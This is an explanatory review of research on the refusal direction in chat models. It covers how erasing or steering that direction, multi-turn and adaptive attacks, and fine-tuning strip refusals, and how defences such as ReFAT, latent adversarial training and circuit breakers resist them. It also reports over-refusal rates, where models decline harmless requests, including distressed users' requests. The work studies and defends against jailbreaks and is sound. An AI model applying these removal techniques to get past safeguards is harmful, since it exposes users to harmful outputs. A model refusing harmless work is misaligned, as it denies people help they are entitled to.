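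The research institute Ai2 trained a second chat model from the same Llama base as Meta's chat model. Erasing the Ai2 model's refusal direction from Meta's model cut refusals from 98 to 36 per cent, and adding it made Meta's model refuse 98 per cent of harmless requests. The two organisations used different training data, yet their models' refusal directions were partly interchangeable, which suggests that the base model constrains where safety training puts the direction.

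### What an extra round of safety training adds

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was already a chat model, to refuse jailbreak prompts. The average harmfulness score of its replies to these prompts fell from 0.65 to 0.05. Their results concern additions to an existing refusal mechanism and provide little evidence about where it came from.

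At each layer, they fitted a linear rule that predicts the activation after training from the one before:

x after = W · (x before) + b

If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector as it is. The researchers split W − I into components at right angles to each other, ordered by how much of the shift each explains. With supervised training, one component was enough in the first ten layers, and the number needed peaked around layer 20. The largest component predicted refusal well in the later layers, and removing the one at layer 25 left the trained model unable to refuse. Smaller components responded to cues typical of particular attacks, such as a fictional setting. After one of these was removed at layer 14, the model stopped refusing one kind of attack but still resisted the others.

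All these components had a cosine similarity near zero with the usual refusal direction. This could mean that training created a new direction, but it is also compatible with training that connects new cues to the existing one. The components describe which part of the old activation triggers a shift, and the shift itself can point elsewhere. For example, suppose the refusal direction is horizontal and training adds half of the vertical coordinate to the horizontal one. A request at (1, 3) then moves to (2.5, 3) and crosses the refusal boundary. The whole shift is along the refusal direction, even though the component is vertical.

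A model that relies on learned cues to recognise attacks misses some attacks that avoid those cues. After safety training with 80 examples of each attack, four known attacks succeeded at most 12 per cent of the time. Prompts reworded to avoid the cues still succeeded 42 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent after 160 examples, even though the training data included such prompts.

### The same training on 75 pretraining runs

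If safety training placed harmful requests securely inside a refusal region, models trained in the same way should have the same weak points. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using 1-billion-parameter base models from a public collection with 25 pretraining data recipes and three runs of each. Runs of the same recipe differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers gave each of the 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, to produce 150 chat models.

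The researchers sampled 20 replies from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For each pair of models, they correlated the two non-refusal rates across prompts and corrected for the noise of having only 20 replies per prompt.

| What the two models share, besides the safety training | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Only the data recipe | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

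The order was the same in all 25 recipes. The gap between the first two rows also appeared in smaller models and with different safety data. When the researchers repeated one pretraining run with its original seed, the resulting chat models had a correlation of only about 0.84 with the originals and with each other. Tiny numerical differences between GPU computations were apparently enough to give a model different weak points.

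Test results for a model may not hold after it is pretrained again, because the attacks that work best depend partly on the pretraining run. Of 91 attack templates, the most successful one on a given model was also the most successful on another model from the same run 67 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of the time on a model from another run of the same data recipe. The pattern of weak points across 50 random prompts identified which of the 75 runs a model came from with 98 per cent accuracy. How often attacks succeed depends more on the data recipe, which accounted for 49 per cent of the variance, compared with 32 per cent for the pretraining run and 19 per cent for the order of the safety examples.

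Models trained identically can therefore differ in which requests they refuse, though they still have a lot in common. The tenth of prompts that worked best against one model worked 93 per cent as often against a model from another run of the same recipe. These are also small models with weak defences, and larger ones may vary less. In a sample that the researchers labelled by hand, the automatic judge counted about a quarter of refusals as answers. Correcting for its errors lowers the average share of jailbreak prompts answered from 53 to 28 per cent. Under the hand labels, agreement was still higher within runs than between them, by 0.16 (95 per cent interval 0.04 to 0.29).

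### Unrelated directions with the same function

Chang and colleagues compared refusal directions in 12 chat models built from three runs of one recipe. Erasing a model's own direction raised the average share of plain harmful requests it answered from 26 to 94 per cent. Models from the same run had nearly parallel directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.947. Models from different runs had an average similarity of −0.02, about what two random directions would give.

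Separately trained models can have dissimilar refusal directions even if they refuse by the same mechanism. Nothing in training ties a concept to particular entries of the activation, so the models have no common axes. The researchers fitted a rotation that aligned two models' activations on the same texts, then used it to map one model's refusal direction into the other. Erasing the rotated direction had on average 90 per cent of the effect of erasing the model's own direction, while erasing the unrotated one did almost nothing. A base model and its chat version share axes because chat training starts from the base model's weights, so a low similarity between their directions is more informative than one between separate runs.

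### How far the projection explains the weak points

All 12 models were less likely to answer prompts with larger projections onto the refusal direction, with correlations of −0.55 to −0.78. To test whether projections also explain why two runs of the same recipe fail on different prompts, the researchers took pairs of such models and correlated the difference in projection on each prompt with the difference in refusal rate. At the layer and token they had fixed in advance, the correlation was 0.31 over 72 pairs. At the last token two layers later, it was 0.58, or about a third of the variance. They had found the later position by exploring the first 12 models but registered it before testing it on the 72 new pairs.

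They also intervened. While one model generated its replies, they shifted its projection on each prompt to match that of a model from another run, after putting both on a common scale. They measured the effect as

closure = [r(edited, other) − r(original, other)] / [r(original, twin) − r(original, other)]

where r is the correlation between two models' answer rates across prompts, and the twin is a model from the original's own pretraining run. In the first three pairs, the edit raised the correlation with the other run's model from between 0.80 and 0.84 to between 0.89 and 0.90, compared with about 0.98 for twins. Over 12 pairs, closure averaged 0.49. Assigning the same projections to the wrong prompts made the two models less alike. About half of the difference in weak points thus depends on a single number per prompt, which is strong support for a graded quantity that affects refusal.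 The other half must depend on something else, such as other directions or later steps in the reply.

In one model, the researchers also varied the strength of steering. The model answered 74 per cent of the jailbreak prompts when pushed two standard deviations towards compliance, 48 per cent without a push, and 21 per cent when pushed equally far towards refusal. The rate fell at each of the six increments between the extremes, a pattern the researchers call "a slope, not a step". As with the earlier dose-response curves, though, the average could hide abrupt changes on single prompts. The 20 replies per prompt at every strength could show whether it does, but the judge's errors would make it look as if the model sometimes answers prompts it always refuses.

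A parallel attempt to read harmfulness at the last token of the request mostly failed. In 71 of the 75 runs, the reading depended almost entirely on which token ended the request, probably because most of the harmful examples ended in a word and most of the harmless ones in punctuation. Other studies that read harmfulness at that position need to rule out the same effect.

### Training after the safety examples

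Developers and users often train a chat model further on data unrelated to safety. Chang and colleagues report results for three released versions of Ai2's OLMo 2 1B, from successive stages of training. The supervised stage introduces the safety examples, and the final reinforcement learning stage adds no more.

| Version of OLMo 2 1B | Jailbreak prompts answered | Plain harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
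|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised learning | 24.8% | 14.7% | 55.7% |
| After preference training | 38.7% | 22.8% | 69.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 42.8% | 22.8% | 70.0% |

Many of the harmless requests come from tests of over-refusal, which is why the model refused so many. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies, made it more likely to answer all three kinds of request. This change looks like a general shift towards compliance rather than a loss of the ability to recognise harm. The last stage, the clearest case of training without safety data, had little effect. Its 4-point rise on jailbreak prompts is about as large as the difference the researchers found between models trained on the same safety examples in a different order.

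According to Chang and colleagues, Fraser and colleagues (2025) found that a model's overall harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning also depends on the random seed. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), a case study of fine-tuning, offers a possible reason for such side effects in its title. If safety has no linear subspace of its own, training that changes other behaviour can easily disturb it.

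Later training could reduce refusal in two ways that refusal rates alone can't distinguish. It could lower the projections of harmful requests onto the refusal direction, or it could leave them unchanged and raise the threshold at which the model refuses. An experimenter could tell which happened by measuring the projections before and after harmless fine-tuning, then finding how far activations must be shifted along the refusal direction to restore refusal in each version.

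### Harmless requests in emotional wording

A boundary can also be too close to harmless requests. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) put a statement of distress, such as "My thoughts are racing", before otherwise unchanged requests to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They counted any reply without a substantive answer as a refusal, even if it offered comfort. The refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 18.2 to 21.4 per cent in Llama, a difference of a handful of requests, and from 5.7 to 22.9 per cent in Qwen. Both models still refused almost all the harmful requests.

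Distress shifted the models' activations for harmless requests towards refusal by 0.16 standard deviations in Llama and 0.21 in Qwen, measured along a direction from a linear probe. Activations for harmful requests hardly moved. But this shift explains very little of the change in behaviour. In Qwen, distress added 3.23 to a score that compares refusing and complying first words, and undoing the shift lowered the score by only 0.05.

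The researchers therefore extended the correction to a subspace. They picked the 32 sparse-autoencoder features whose directions were closest to the refusal direction, calculated the average change distress caused in each one, and subtracted that change at the last token of the prompt. The table shows refusal rates on harmless requests.

| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 18.2% | 5.7% |
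| Distress added | 21.4% | 22.9% |
| Distress, measured shift subtracted once | 20.8% | 18.8% |
| Distress, shift subtracted 20 times over (Llama) or 10 times over (Qwen) | 7.3% | 7.3% |

Subtracting the measured shift once undid about a sixth of the increase in refusals in Llama and a quarter in Qwen. Much of distress's effect on refusal must therefore lie outside this subspace, at other tokens or in other layers. Amplifying the subtraction left Llama refusing far fewer harmless requests than it did with neutral wording, so the amplified version does more than reverse the emotional effect and works more like ordinary steering away from refusal.

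Even so, the amplified correction was fairly selective. Llama still gave no harmful answers, and Qwen answered 2.1 per cent of harmful requests. This suggests that plain harmful requests lie much further from the boundary than these harmless ones. Jailbreak prompts often lie closer, but Miao and colleagues did not report combining them with the correction. The correction also lowered Qwen's score on a test of general knowledge from 65.0 to 61.5 per cent, while Llama's rose slightly. Both models gave more useful answers to distressed users but sometimes dropped the empathy. Of the 61 Qwen replies that had combined an answer with empathy, 18 became plain answers.

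## Training intended to make refusal harder to remove

If attacks and erasure succeed because refusal depends on a single direction, training that changes this dependence should help. Testing each defence therefore also provides evidence about the geometry of refusal. Training might move harmful requests further from the boundary, add other routes to refusal, or make the layers better at correcting disturbances. It might also just make the direction harder to find, in which case an erasure test would overstate the model's security.

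### Refusing with the direction removed

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, began by studying how attacks work in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Four kinds of attack pushed the activations of harmful requests away from refusal, roughly along the refusal direction. When the researchers reset the activations' projection onto this direction to its average for unaltered harmful requests, the attacks largely stopped working.

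Their method, ReFAT, trains a model to refuse while the direction is missing. For a fraction p of the harmful training examples, the computer removes the refusal direction at every layer. Averaged over examples, the loss is

L = −p·log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed) − (1 − p)·log P(refusal | harmful request) − log P(answer | harmless request)

The direction moves as the weights change, so the researchers recalculate it every four training steps. After training, the model runs normally. The table gives the attack success rate when the researchers then set the projection onto the direction to its average on harmless prompts. The middle column gives the rate for ordinary refusal training on the same data.

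| Model | Original | Refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

In Llama and Mistral, most of the gain came from removing the direction during training. In Gemma, the refusal examples alone produced more than half of the gain. ReFAT also helped against attacks in the prompt. The success rate of machine-generated attack strings fell from 27.1 to 13.3 per cent in Llama and from 63.5 to 16.6 per cent in Mistral. General-knowledge scores changed by less than a point, and the share of harmless XSTest questions that the models answered fell by at most 4 points. The prompt attacks were standard ones that weren't designed to defeat ReFAT. Some still succeeded by getting Llama to use Italian or slang, which is very different from the English requests used to find the direction.

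In examples from Yu and colleagues, the trained Llama opens with a friendly phrase when the refusal direction is removed, but then declines the request. This suggests that training added a refusal mechanism that acts later in the reply.

Later work supports the idea behind ReFAT more than its original procedure. Coalson and Hong (2026) left ReFAT out of their comparison in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* because it has no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its results. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recalculated the direction while training Llama 3 8B. When they erased the trained model's refusal direction, 75.8 per cent of harmful requests still succeeded. When they instead calculated the direction once, before training, only 0.2 per cent succeeded under the same test.

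DeepRefusal, the version by Xie and colleagues, removes the fixed direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens during training. It also starts some replies with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, which the model must learn to break off. In a separate series of runs, attacks that erased the direction succeeded 73.5 per cent of the time when the removal probability in training was 0.3, and 3.3 per cent when it was 0.5. Over-refusal rose from 23.5 to 28.5 per cent with that change, and reached 49.5 per cent when training always removed the direction.

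In Llama 2 7B, DeepRefusal seems to have partly moved refusal to a new direction. Erasing the original model's direction from the trained model had no effect, but erasing a newly calculated one let 36.9 per cent of harmful requests succeed.

Coalson and Hong try to prevent this by repeating the process. In each of ten rounds, they search for a direction that controls refusal, add it to a list, and train the model to refuse with every direction on the list removed. Afterwards, erasing all ten directions from Llama 3 8B raised attack success only from 0 to 1 per cent. They also trained a comparison model with only the newest direction removed in each round, and erasing all ten of its directions raised attack success to 97 per cent. That model also had several directions that caused refusals when added, so counting such directions doesn't measure redundancy, as the search for independent refusal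 directions had already suggested.

The model behind the 1 per cent result could have learned to treat the absence of the directions as a sign of harm, because they were missing only from harmful requests during training. Erasing them would then trigger refusal by itself. Erasing the same ten directions from harmless requests would test this. ReFAT's test is less vulnerable to this problem because it sets the projection to the harmless average, whereas training set it to zero.

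### Disturbing activations in any direction

Latent adversarial training (LAT) doesn't single out the refusal direction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes it as a loop with two steps. The first searches for a change to the activations that makes the model misbehave, and the second trains the model to behave well despite that change. If δ is the disturbance and ε its greatest permitted length, training looks for weights that minimise

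max over |δ| ≤ ε of −log P(refusal | x + δ)

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that latent adversarial training (LAT) concentrated refusal in fewer directions in Llama 2 7B. They subtracted the activations of 100 harmless requests from those of 100 harmful ones and split the differences into perpendicular components. The two largest components accounted for about 74 per cent of the variation after LAT, compared with about 54 per cent in the original model.

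They then erased from each model a direction calculated from its own activations. The LAT model refused 16.9 per cent of harmful requests and the original 20.4 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. A model trained with disturbances only to its input vectors refused 38.1 per cent. Erasing the LAT model's direction reduced refusals the most in all three models. These results come from one old model, but tests of Llama 3 8B by Xie and colleagues are consistent with them. The table gives their attack success rates.

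| Training added to Llama 3 8B | Original model's direction erased | Own direction erased | Harmful opening supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 92.5% | 86.8% |
| Refusal training | 70.8% | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| LAT | 87.5% | 91.0% | 0.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 48.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| DeepRefusal | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

LAT blocked the supplied openings completely but gave almost no protection against erasure. It also works well against attacks in the prompt. In Coalson and Hong's tests of six such attacks on Llama 3 8B, LAT cut the average success rate from 10.9 to 2.0 per cent, even though three of the attacks optimised their prompts against each trained model. Across five models, the attacks' success rate averaged 2.1 per cent with LAT and 1.6 per cent with Coalson and Hong's own ten-direction method, a difference that was not statistically significant.

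This is evidence against the idea that refusal fails under attack because it depends on a single direction. A model can still depend on one direction and resist most attack prompts. Latent adversarial training (LAT) probably either moves harmful requests further from the boundary between refusal and compliance or reduces how far a prompt can shift them. We could distinguish these explanations by measuring the projections of attack prompts onto the refusal direction before and after training.

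### Diverting harmful activations

ReFAT and LAT both teach a model to refuse. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, instead try to stop it from producing harmful text once refusal has failed. They train on harmful answers, often without the requests that led to them, and on ordinary conversations that the model should handle as before. At chosen layers, the two losses are

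rerouting loss = max(0, cos(x new, x original)) on harmful text

retain loss = |x new − x original| on ordinary text

The rerouting loss reaches zero once the new activation is at a right angle to the original or points away from it. If harmful text originally had the activation (3, 1), then (−1, 3), (1, −3) and (−3, −1) would all give a loss of zero. The loss doesn't specify a meaningful new activation, so the model often produces gibberish instead of a refusal. In one example from Llama 3 8B, the activations began to diverge at layer 10 while the model was still reading a supplied harmful opening.

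Average attack success over ten test conditions fell from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent in Llama 3 8B and from 76.7 to 9.8 per cent in Mistral 7B. Capability scores fell by less than 1 per cent. Refusals of ordinary user requests rose from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent in Llama and from 2.0 to 3.4 per cent in Mistral.

Zou and colleagues also tested a simpler method that came close to matching circuit breakers. They trained a probe to detect harmful activations and stopped the reply when it found any. With over-refusal held at the same 6.2 per cent, the probe cut Llama's average over five conditions from 32.6 to 6.8 per cent, and circuit breakers cut it to 3.1 per cent. Circuit breakers may therefore work much like a detector built into the weights. If so, they should fail when harmful text doesn't produce activations that look harmful.

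Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, found that circuit breakers gave a Llama model little protection against conversations that approach a harmful subject gradually over several turns. The original study had not tested such conversations. With circuit breakers, 54.2 per cent of the automated attempts succeeded, only slightly fewer than on the original model. In five conversations that the researchers ran by hand, a probe generally classified less of the final harmful answer as harmful when more of the earlier turns were in the context. The automated scores are rough, because the scoring model's judgements of success didn't always match the researchers' own. *D-Judge* (2026) reports more protection against five other multi-turn attacks, with average success falling from 45.6 to 17.0 per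 cent.

Attacks designed against the defence succeeded even more often. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, adapted an attack on the model's input vectors and reached a 100 per cent success rate, where Zou and colleagues had reported 9.6 per cent for Llama. Such an attack needs the weights and can use inputs that no text would produce, so the result is little evidence of what ordinary users could do. But defences commonly fail against attacks adapted to them, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes adaptive attacks that fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences.

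Erasure tests can overstate how well circuit breakers protect refusal. In a Llama model trained with circuit breakers, erasing the refusal direction computed from that model let only 1.2 per cent of harmful requests succeed, but erasing the direction computed from the original model let 48.0 per cent succeed. The trained model still used the original direction to refuse, but the usual method no longer found it.

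### Longer and more varied refusals

Chat models tend to refuse in the same few words. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this repetition concentrates refusal in one direction. They trained three small models on refusals that open with a neutral overview of the topic, then decline, then explain why. The table gives refusal rates on harmful requests after the researchers erased a direction from the weights.

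| Model | Standard refusals | Extended refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% |

Training lowered general-knowledge scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points and made the models somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers did not test for over-refusal. The attack was partly adapted to the defence, since they recalculated every candidate direction in the trained model and kept the one that removed the most refusals without making the text too incoherent.

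Abu Shairah and colleagues say that extended-refusal training spread refusal over many dimensions, so harmful and harmless requests stay apart after erasure. Their measurements for Llama 2 don't fit this explanation well. After erasure, the two groups' averages were farther apart in the standard model, which mostly complied (a distance of 83.3), than in the extended-refusal model, which mostly refused (61.0).

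The defence might also work by delaying refusal. All the candidate directions were taken from activations on the prompt, but the trained model starts its response with an overview that could also begin a compliant answer, and refuses only afterwards. If the model decides to refuse during the overview, a direction from the prompt would miss that decision, as seems to happen in reasoning models. Erasing a direction taken from just before the refusing sentence would test this.

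Varying the opening words of refusals may matter more than including an explanation. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) links the weakness of the refusal direction in OLMo 2 1B to repetitive openings. Labunets uses the stable rank of a matrix. This is the sum of the squared strengths of its components divided by the largest squared strength. Three components with strengths 3, 1 and 1 have a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2, while three equal components have a stable rank of 3. Training on varied openings could raise the stable rank of the changes in activations and make refusal harder to erase.

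### Tying harmfulness to refusal

*HARC*, whose name stands for harmfulness-and-refusal coupling, starts from the finding that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. To Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness and refusal directions, both taken from the prompt, the researchers added two from the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply:

reply harmfulness = harmful answers − harmless answers

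reply refusal = refusals − harmful answers

In a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, persona attacks lowered the refusal signal in the prompt but kept the harmfulness signal. Rewriting a request in innocent language lowered only the harmfulness signal, and disguising it as a coding task lowered both. During the reply, both signals recovered strongly for the persona and rewriting attacks, but only moderately for the coding attack. The researchers conclude that the refusal signal recovers too late to change a reply already under way.

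Part of this recovery may come from plotting each attack's signals at the token where they peaked, which makes a recovery look larger. The text also contains the harmful words by then, so a harmfulness reading is expected. Still, the claim that the signal arrives too late fits Kwon's finding that steering in the second half of a reply restored few refusals.

The training objective rewards high readings on harmful requests and penalises positive ones on harmless requests. With h and f for the cosine similarities with the harmfulness and refusal directions, the loss is

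harmful request: max(0, 0.5 − h) + max(0, 0.5 − f)

harmless request: max(0, h) + max(0, f)

A harmful request with h = 0.6 and f = 0.1 has a loss of 0.4, all from the refusal term. The same formula applies to the two reply directions. Another term trains the model to write refusals, and a final one keeps its predictions on harmless requests close to the original model's. Training recalculates the directions every 200 steps and applies the loss at up to four layers, chosen because harmfulness and refusal are most separate there.

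The loss raises both the harmfulness and refusal readings on the same requests, but despite the method's name, no term makes refusal depend on harmfulness. Training still brought the two prompt directions closer together in the chosen layers.

In the results below, attack harm is a judge's average score, rescaled so that 0 is a firm refusal and 1 is full compliance. It is not the share of attacks that succeeded. Capability is an average over five tests. Each cell gives the value before and after training.

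| Model | Attack harm | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, CoCoNot | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.43 → 0.09 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% | 66.8% → 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.13 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% | 71.4% → 71.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.62 → 0.06 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% | 79.3% → 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.52 → 0.15 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% | 79.8% → 78.5% |

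These are good results for the smaller models, but over-refusal rose in both large ones. Circuit breakers, retested under the same conditions, lowered attack harm to 0.12 in the small Llama but only to 0.51 in the small Qwen.

The coding attack weakened only slightly in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.35 to 0.29. *HARC* attributes this to a weak training signal for activations at right angles to both directions. This explanation can't be right as stated, because cosine similarity changes fastest with angle at 90 degrees. More likely, requests disguised as code are too unlike the plain harmful requests in the training data.

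Over three attacks on the small Llama, average harm was 0.49 for the original model and 0.23 after training without either coupling loss. It fell to 0.12 with the prompt loss alone, 0.11 with the reply loss alone and 0.12 with both. The coupling losses clearly help, but combining them reduced over-refusal without improving resistance to attack. The late recovery of the signals therefore matters less to the method's success than the argument for it implies.

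The researchers did not test attacks designed against HARC. Further fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples returned the small Llama to its original behaviour, compared with about 400 for circuit breakers. HARC seems to move many attack prompts back to the refusal side of the boundary without adding a separate route to refusal. If harmfulness and refusal now share more of a direction, erasing one could remove more of the other.

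### Costs that depend on the test

Estimates of over-refusal vary widely between studies. Yu and colleagues found that a released LAT version of Llama 3 8B answered 98.0 per cent of harmless XSTest questions, slightly more than the original. Coalson and Hong, apparently testing the same model, got 60 per cent. Yu and colleagues scored replies with classifiers built to judge safety, while Coalson and Hong searched 50 replies for refusal phrases. Their figures for the share of harmless questions answered are:

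| Model | Original | LAT | DeepRefusal | Ten-direction method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 72% | 10% | 60% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 60% | 70% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 76% | 34% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 74% | 62% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 94% | 86% | 72% | 96% |

With 50 questions, each one counts for 2 percentage points, so only the larger differences are informative. The training lowers the answer rate mainly on questions that sound alarming. On a broad set of ordinary requests, Llama 3 8B answered 98.9 per cent before the ten-direction training and 98.3 per cent after it.

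Even these figures may be too favourable. The training data for ReFAT, DeepRefusal, circuit breakers and the ten-direction method all included XSTest questions. The researchers generally tested on different questions of the same type. HARC's training data came from other sources, which makes its low XSTest figures for the small models more convincing.

This training harms some capabilities more than general-knowledge tests show. Xie and colleagues found that LAT lowered Llama 3 8B's score on grade-school mathematics from 75.4 to 60.4 per cent, although its general-knowledge score fell by only 2 points. DeepRefusal lowered the mathematics score by 3 points, but it lowered a conversation score from 6.9 to 5.9 out of 10.

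### Measurements that would separate the explanations

A low attack success rate can't show why a defence works, or even that it does. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that it is unclear how anyone would confirm robustness to text attacks, because searching for the prompts that might succeed is so hard. Measurements inside the model can at least separate the possible explanations. An idealised case of each predicts the following:

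| Measurement after training | Boundary further away | Redundant routes | Deeper region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push along the original direction needed to end refusal | Larger | Very large, or no push works | Larger |
| Attack success after erasing one direction | Often still high | Low | Often still high |
| Share of a small disturbance that survives to later layers | Unchanged | Unchanged | Smaller |

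The second row needs tests with several versions of the direction, including the original model's, a newly calculated one and one taken from the reply. It also needs a test that erases random directions, to rule out general damage. The number of directions erased should then vary. In an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, Winninger found that erasing one direction raised attack success from 1 to 77 per cent, and erasing five raised it to 96 per cent. If the routes are redundant, attack success should stay low until the last one is gone. By this standard, the evidence of redundancy is best for DeepRefusal in Llama 3 8B and the ten-direction method, and there is almost none for LAT.

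The studies of these defences count replies and compare directions, but they don't measure how disturbances shrink from layer to layer, so none has shown that training deepens a refusal region. LAT is a good defence to test for this because its objective rewards a model for refusing despite a disturbance. A model could meet that objective by damping the disturbance or just by starting further from the boundary. Starting further away would resemble the effect of safety training on many-shot attacks, which it delayed but did not stop. Running the small-push test on both the original and the LAT model would distinguish between these explanations.
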